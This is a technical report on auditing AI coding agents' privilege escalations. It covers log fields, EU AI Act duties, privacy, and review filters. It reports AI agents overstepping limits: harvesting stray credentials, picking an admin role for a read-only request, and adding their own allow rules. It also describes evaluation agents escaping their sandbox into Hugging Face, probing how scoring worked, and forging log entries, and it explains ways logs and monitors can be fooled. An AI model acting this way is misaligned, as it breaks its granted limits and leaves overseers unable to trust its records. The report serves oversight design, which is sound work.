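|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token with `act` and `scope` (Jones and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes, as a scope | no, unless the agent gets a wider token only when it needs one |
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | no standard field | yes | partly, as a list of enabled tools | no, though an earlier refusal may suggest it |
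| Proposed log contents (Surapani and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes, as scope and token claims | can be inferred from the matched rule and approval status |
| NIST concept paper and principles (Booth and colleagues) | a goal | a goal | no log fields yet | no log fields yet |

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has logging duties for high-risk AI systems, which include some of those used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. Three articles matter here:

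- Article 12 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must support traceability, including by helping to identify situations in which the system may present a risk.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
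- Article 26 puts the same minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

The Act leaves the choice of log fields open and does not require one for the privilege an action used. Surapani and colleagues write that it prescribes outcomes, not architectures. An escalation could well be an event that helps to identify a risk, so a provider would still have good reason to log it.

Articles 19 and 26 cover logs only to the extent that the provider or deployer controls them. If a company's agent changes a record at an outside service, neither the provider nor the deployer normally controls the service's log. The company could keep every log the law requires and still have no copy of the entry that shows what happened at the service.

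These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date, and it attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12. Its compliance checklist also presents four requirements as general, including recording the period of each use, but Article 12 imposes them only on certain biometric identification systems. The checklist is therefore not a reliable guide to the law.

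Most coding and calendar assistants probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks even in the fields listed in Annex III, but it never exempts systems that profile people.

### Private data in agent logs

A complete agent log could contain Alice's request, the text of her emails, the agent's reasoning and the claims in her token. Surapani and colleagues point out that this makes the log a valuable target for attackers. Storage is a much smaller problem. Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 records a day would produce 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year.

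Sharif's remedy is to store hashes of inputs and outputs in the audit trail instead of the raw text. An organisation that needs the original text keeps it in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the record's identifier. Someone who has the original request can check that it matches the log, but the request can't be read from the log alone.

Hashing does little to protect short or predictable text. If a tool's only parameter is one of 500 employee numbers, anyone with the log can hash all 500 and see which one matches. A keyed hash, which also takes a secret key as input, would prevent this as long as the key stays secret, but the draft does not require keyed hashing.

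Hashing makes the reviewer's work harder, as Claude Code's hidden commands do, because the reviewer can't tell from `parameters_hash` whether the assistant deleted one meeting or a thousand.

A person may also ask an organisation to erase their data, but erasure conflicts with a hash chain meant to expose deletions. Sharif would replace the erased record with a *tombstone*, which keeps the record's identifier, time and place in the chain but removes its content. The hash stored in the next record no longer matches the changed record, so the tombstone also contains the original hash, and checking software accepts the break.

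An intruder who can edit the log could exploit this exception by replacing an incriminating entry with a tombstone and copying in the original hash, which is available in the next record. The checking software would accept the tombstone as a lawful erasure. An organisation that uses tombstones should therefore keep a separate, signed list of the erasures it has approved.

Surapani and colleagues list other remedies, including encryption of selected fields, access only for stated purposes, limits on retention, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Encryption suits investigations because an investigator can get the key for one case. Differential privacy would help an organisation publish how often its agents escalate, but not examine a particular deletion.

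The token can also contain less information about the user. Jones and colleagues recommend including only the minimum data necessary, which may mean identifying the user by a pseudonym. The calendar service could then log "user 8f3a" and the assistant's identity, while Alice's employer keeps the list linking that pseudonym to her. If the employer deletes the list before an investigation, the service's log will still show which agent deleted the meeting, but not for whom.

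## How reviewers could find the agent actions that needed escalation

Neither Codex nor Claude Code logs whether a tool call needed the rights it received, so a reviewer has to find out what would have happened under the baseline permissions. The agent can try each command in the sandbox before it asks for more rights. The software can evaluate the baseline rules alongside the rules in force and log both results. Or the reviewer can work out the baseline result later from the command and the settings.

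### Trying the sandbox first

When a command fails in the sandbox and then succeeds outside it, as in the `express` installation, the log contains both results needed for the dependence test. Most calls add no overhead, because a command that succeeds in the sandbox doesn't run again. A command that fails there adds a second run, plus the time the user or automated reviewer takes to decide whether to allow it.

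But a command can also fail in the sandbox for reasons unrelated to the sandbox's restrictions. Suppose a project has an unreliable test that fails one time in five. The agent runs the tests in the sandbox, the unreliable one fails, and the agent asks to run them again outside. The user agrees, and every test passes. The log looks much as it would if the sandbox had blocked a download, yet a second run inside the sandbox would have had a four in five chance of passing.

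The reviewer therefore needs evidence that the sandbox itself blocked something. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the events that Codex can export, including each decision by its network proxy to allow or deny a connection. A denial during the failed attempt makes it much more likely that the action needed escalation. File errors are harder to interpret, because "permission denied" can come from the sandbox or from the file's ordinary permission bits. If the user's own account can't write to the file either, the attempt outside the sandbox will also fail.

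A command can also report success in the sandbox without doing everything it was meant to do. For example, a build tool that can't download the latest version of a library may use an old cached copy and exit normally. The call then appears in the log to have needed no escalation, although network access would have changed the result.

Running a command twice is also not always safe. If a script renames the project's files and then uploads them, the sandbox may allow the renaming but block the upload, so the second attempt starts with files that are already renamed. Trying the sandbox first suits installations and most tests better than it suits changes to a database.

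The two attempts also have to be the same action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks. The assistant changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log leaves out the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the final email was routine or a way around the policy. Even with both attempts in the log, the reviewer can't tell whether the second email needed approval, because the policy check might have allowed the new text without it.

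### Logging both answers

The Linux file check comes close to computing both answers when it tries the permission bits before any capability. Agent software could do it deliberately for every tool call:

```
baseline = allowed(call, baseline_rules)
actual   = allowed(call, current_rules)
log(call, baseline, actual)
if actual:
    run(call)
```

Only `actual` decides whether the call runs, so the user sees no difference and no command runs twice.

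Nian and colleagues report the closest measurement of the delay. They tested Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls before they run, checks each one against a policy, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and it added more than 23.1 milliseconds to only 1% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice. Aegis does not compare two sets of rules, but the measured delay includes a round trip to a separate service, so checking a second set within that service would probably add less time than the first check.

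Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These results show that software can make and record a decision before each call, but not that it can predict everything a command will do. For example, the text `python build.py` doesn't reveal that the script will download a file.

The sandbox is a better place for the comparison because it checks file and network operations as they happen. When a call is allowed to run outside the sandbox, the software could keep running the checks without enforcing them, and log every operation they would have blocked. One call can cause thousands of operations, so the log would need to combine repeated operations, such as 300 connections to the same server.

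This method can overcount, because a command may use an extra privilege that it doesn't need. Many tools check for updates when they start, and carry on if they can't connect. Outside the sandbox the connection succeeds, so the log records an operation that the baseline would have blocked, even though the command would have finished without it.

### Working it out later

A reviewer can also apply the dependence test to an existing log. The `express` download, for instance, probably needed its exception unless the package was already in a local cache. Doing this afterward doesn't slow the agent, but a person or program has to judge each call.

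Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log has. Claude Code's default log has this problem because it omits the commands. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a log can also record tool calls without the version of the policy that allowed them, which leaves reviewers unsure which version to check the calls against.

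Even a complete command can mislead a reviewer if it runs a script, because the command may not show what the script does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the auto mode classifier judges what the script does, not just the command that starts it. A reviewer would need the script as it was when it ran, but the agent may have changed or deleted it since.

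Nian and colleagues also report a way to recover information when logs are missing altogether. It works only if the model's operator adds hidden statistical signals to the text as the model writes. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. After the researchers removed every agent identifier, that share fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Even perfect attribution would not show which permissions an agent used.

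For new products, logging both answers in the sandbox looks like the best default because it covers every call without repeating any. Where a failed attempt was followed by a success, that adds stronger evidence. Inferring afterwards whether an action needed escalation is mainly useful for old logs.

### A minimal record

The table combines fields into a minimal record for identifying tool calls that depend on elevated privilege. No product or standard defines this combination, although most of the fields already exist somewhere.

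| Field | Example for `npm install express` | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | the command, folder, time and call identifier | what the agent did |
| Baseline answer | refuse: no network access under rules version 14 | whether the call needed escalation |
| Actual answer | allow | whether the call had permission to run |
| Right used | connection to the npm registry | which permission to narrow or withdraw |
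| Granted by | Alice, at a prompt | who made the decision |
| Duration | this call only | whether later calls could rely on the same grant |
| Stated reason | "Download express for the web server" | what the escalation was for |
| Result | success | whether the action worked |

A call is privilege-dependent if the baseline answer is "refuse", the actual answer is "allow" and the call succeeds. The baseline answer also needs a third value, "unknown", for calls where the software can't determine it. If the software recorded "allow" instead, those calls would not appear on the reviewer's list.

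An action may use a much narrower permission than the agent was granted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked it. If the role had been granted, viewing the bills later would have depended on that role, but reviewers could have seen from a record naming the billing permission that a far smaller role was enough.

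Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its classifier so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Similarly, a reviewer could compare the command with the user's request before reading the agent's stated reason.

The record covers only part of what an organisation needs. Shi and DiFranzo follow an agent's action through seven stages, which include checking the result, repairing damage and letting affected people challenge what happened. In 63 public papers and documents about agents, they found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37, but of recovery in only two. (They examined what was public, so some products may have recovery features that these documents don't mention.)

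### An invented log of 1,000 tool calls

Suppose a team's agents make 1,000 tool calls in a week. Their sandbox lets them write to the project folder but blocks network access, and a few standing rules let common commands run outside the sandbox. The numbers in this example are invented, but two are based on Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, where 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode and users approve 97% of permission prompts.

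| How the call ran | Calls | Privilege-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | 620 | 0 |
| Outside it, under a standing rule | 30 | 0 |
| Outside it, after the agent asked and the user approved | 58 | 36 |
| Not at all, because the user refused | 2 | 0 |
| Outside it, under an earlier approval for the session | 40 | 32 |
| In a session in bypass mode | 250 | 22 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 |

Three of the 1,000 calls did harm. In a bypass session, an agent posted a file containing an access key to a public website. Under a session approval, another agent changed a user's startup settings so that a program ran at every login. Inside the sandbox, a third agent deleted a folder of work that nobody had saved elsewhere.

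A reviewer could filter the log in three ways:

| Filter | Calls to read | Privilege-dependent calls found | Privilege-dependent calls missed | Harmful calls found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode held: bypass | 250 | 22 | 68 | the posted key |
| Escalation requested | 60 | 36 | 54 | none |
| Dependence established | 90 | 90 | 0 | the posted key and the changed settings |

If each call takes one minute to review, filtering by mode takes more than four hours and finds the fewest privilege-dependent calls. Filtering by request takes an hour but misses every call that relied on an earlier approval. It also misses every call in the bypass sessions, because agents have no reason to ask there. A reviewer who combined these two filters would read 310 calls and still miss the changed startup settings.

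The dependence filter takes an hour and a half. It leaves out the two requests that the user refused, because those calls never ran. They are worth adding because they may show what an agent was trying to do. The filter also misses the call that deleted the folder, because the agent could delete anything in the project without extra rights. To find that call, the reviewer would have to search for all destructive actions, whatever permissions they used.

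The table also assumes that the software can determine the baseline answer for every call. Suppose it can't do so for 15 calls in the bypass sessions, 6 of which depended on extra rights. The filter would then find 84 calls and miss those 6. If the reviewer also read the 15 unknowns, they would read 99 calls in total and find the missing 6.

#### Standing rules change the count

The 30 calls under standing rules count as baseline in this example. If the reviewer used the sandbox alone as the baseline, perhaps 25 of them would count as privilege-dependent because they needed the network.

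OpenAI uses rules like these for its own engineers. One sample rule lets Codex run `kubectl get` outside the sandbox without approval, so it can inspect Kubernetes resources. The rule as written would also allow `kubectl get secrets` unless another rule blocks it. A reviewer who filters for requested escalations would not see that call.

The dependence test finds few escalations when the baseline includes broad permission rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow an interpreter such as Python at another 43%. An agent that can run any Python program can do nearly everything a shell can do, so a rule that allows Python is nearly as broad as one that allows any shell command. Auto mode ignores these broad rules,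 but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

A baseline that is too narrow, by contrast, can fill the log with routine actions, as routine overrides did in Norwegian hospitals. If the sandbox blocked something programmers did often, the 90 calls could become several hundred.

### When an earlier escalation makes an ordinary action possible

Suppose Alice approves a call that copies a customer list from a protected folder into the project. Two hours later, the agent reads the copy inside the sandbox and uses real customers' names in a test file. Only the copying needed elevated privilege, but the agent could not have used the names without that copy.

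The later action depends on the escalation *indirectly*. Let *s* be the state of the machine when the agent reads the copy, and *s*′ the state it would have been in without the escalated call. Write succeeds(*a*, *B*, *s*) for whether action *a* works with the baseline permissions *B* in state *s*. The action depends indirectly on the earlier call when

succeeds(*a*, *B*, *s*) = true and succeeds(*a*, *B*, *s*′) = false.

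A reviewer could start from an escalation that looks suspicious and follow its effects forward. This would be more practical than having software mark every file that an escalated call writes and everything the agent later makes from those files, because the marks would spread quickly. One approved installation of `express` on Monday could mark every build and test for the rest of the week, since they all use the library.

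Current logs make it difficult to find the actions that needed escalation. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so reviewers have to infer the connections between steps. If the minimal record also listed the files each escalated call wrote, reviewers could at least search for later calls that mention those files.

An agent can escalate its own privileges by using one approved call to add an allow rule to its settings. Every later call under that rule then looks ordinary. Anthropic's classifier blocks changes to the agent's permission settings by default. A log should record any such change as a separate event and keep the old rules, so that a reviewer can check later calls against the permissions the session started with.

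### Credentials nobody meant the agent to have

In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. It searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for help. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this because the tokens could belong to a different task.

Suppose such an agent finds Alice's token for a payroll service and uses it. The service records a valid request from Alice, whose account is allowed to read payroll data. If the sandbox allows connections to that service, the agent's log also shows an ordinary call. The dependence test finds nothing because neither set of rules specifies which credentials the agent may use.

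The organisation can fix this by adding credentials to the baseline. It lists the credentials it has issued to the agent for the task, and the baseline answer becomes "refuse" for any call that uses a different one. The log then needs an identifier for each credential.

Reviewers can easily find actions that needed escalation when the agent's software supplies the credential. This is much harder when a script reads the credential from a file, because the tool call may not show it. A proxy could check outgoing requests, though it would have to decrypt most of them first. If each agent had its own short-lived token, the remote service could also notice when a request from an agent's machine used a user's personal token instead.

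### How much an approval shows

Alice may not have considered a request even if the record names her as the person who granted the right. Anthropic reported in its earlier account of auto mode that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more critically than permission prompts.

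Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that doesn't explain the decline within sessions as well.

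Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that a tester had blocked.

Other tests of the classifier give very different error rates. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, but this is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky actions were file edits that never reached the classifier.

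The high miss rate in that stress test may reflect its choice of scenarios more than ordinary use. Still, a reviewer shouldn't treat the classifier's permission or the user's approval as proof that a call was safe.

Either kind of approval would be more useful as evidence if the log included a few more details. For a person, it could record how many prompts they had already answered that session and how long they spent on this one. For a classifier, it could record which of the user's messages it treated as authorisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as authorising more than it did. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

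### How OpenAI reviews Codex alerts

According to its May 2026 account, OpenAI's security team starts a review when security software on an employee's computer reports unusual Codex activity, rather than working from a list of escalations. An AI triage agent then reads the Codex log, including the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any network blocks. The security team uses the triage agent's analysis to decide whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something that needs a fuller investigation.

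This gives the reviewer far fewer events to read, and the log supplies context that the security alert lacks. But the process depends on the first alert. If an agent uses a session approval to read a private file and the security software doesn't flag it, the triage agent may never look at the call. Reviewing a weekly sample of privilege-dependent calls would cover some of these missed calls.

OpenAI gives no figures for how often the triage agent is right. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the sandbox blocks commands or prompts users, and which sandbox settings need adjusting.

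### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a short timeline, and OpenAI's longer technical report dates many events to the minute.

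On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from privileged roles on an internal service that supplied software packages to the agents. This alert led OpenAI to the intrusion. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also found the package service's hostname and the same outside storage account. These matches connected the two investigations, and neither company would probably have made the connection from its own logs alone.

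Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network scanning to the evaluation but advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they found an administrator-level compromise of the package service, including an unauthorised user account. Better privilege records might have made the pattern clearer, but in both cases the responders already had enough information to know that something was wrong.

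A filter for privilege-dependent actions would have found the new administrator accounts. It would probably have missed the improvised message board, because the agents could post there with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. The agents also used Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and those requests could look like the users' normal access.

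The incident also included a clear case of indirect dependence. On 19 July, agents in a separate run recovered secret key material that earlier agents had left in a storage area anyone could read. They needed no extra rights to read it, but it was there only because of the earlier agents' actions.

OpenAI later ran Codex's automated reviewer, which examines tool calls that need elevated permissions, on some of the agents' recorded sessions. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. This is the most direct evidence that reviewing escalations can find serious misuse. However, OpenAI tested its own product after the event and does not report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged.

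METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on the agents' own records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They used about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board to establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

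The transcripts also contained the agents' reasoning, which a service's access log would not record. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. It believes its records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. There was also far too much to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on the work.

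METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent had made one command appear in place of another. These entries were small, obvious tests, and METR could not rule out that it had missed less obvious ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but the two findings may concern different runs.
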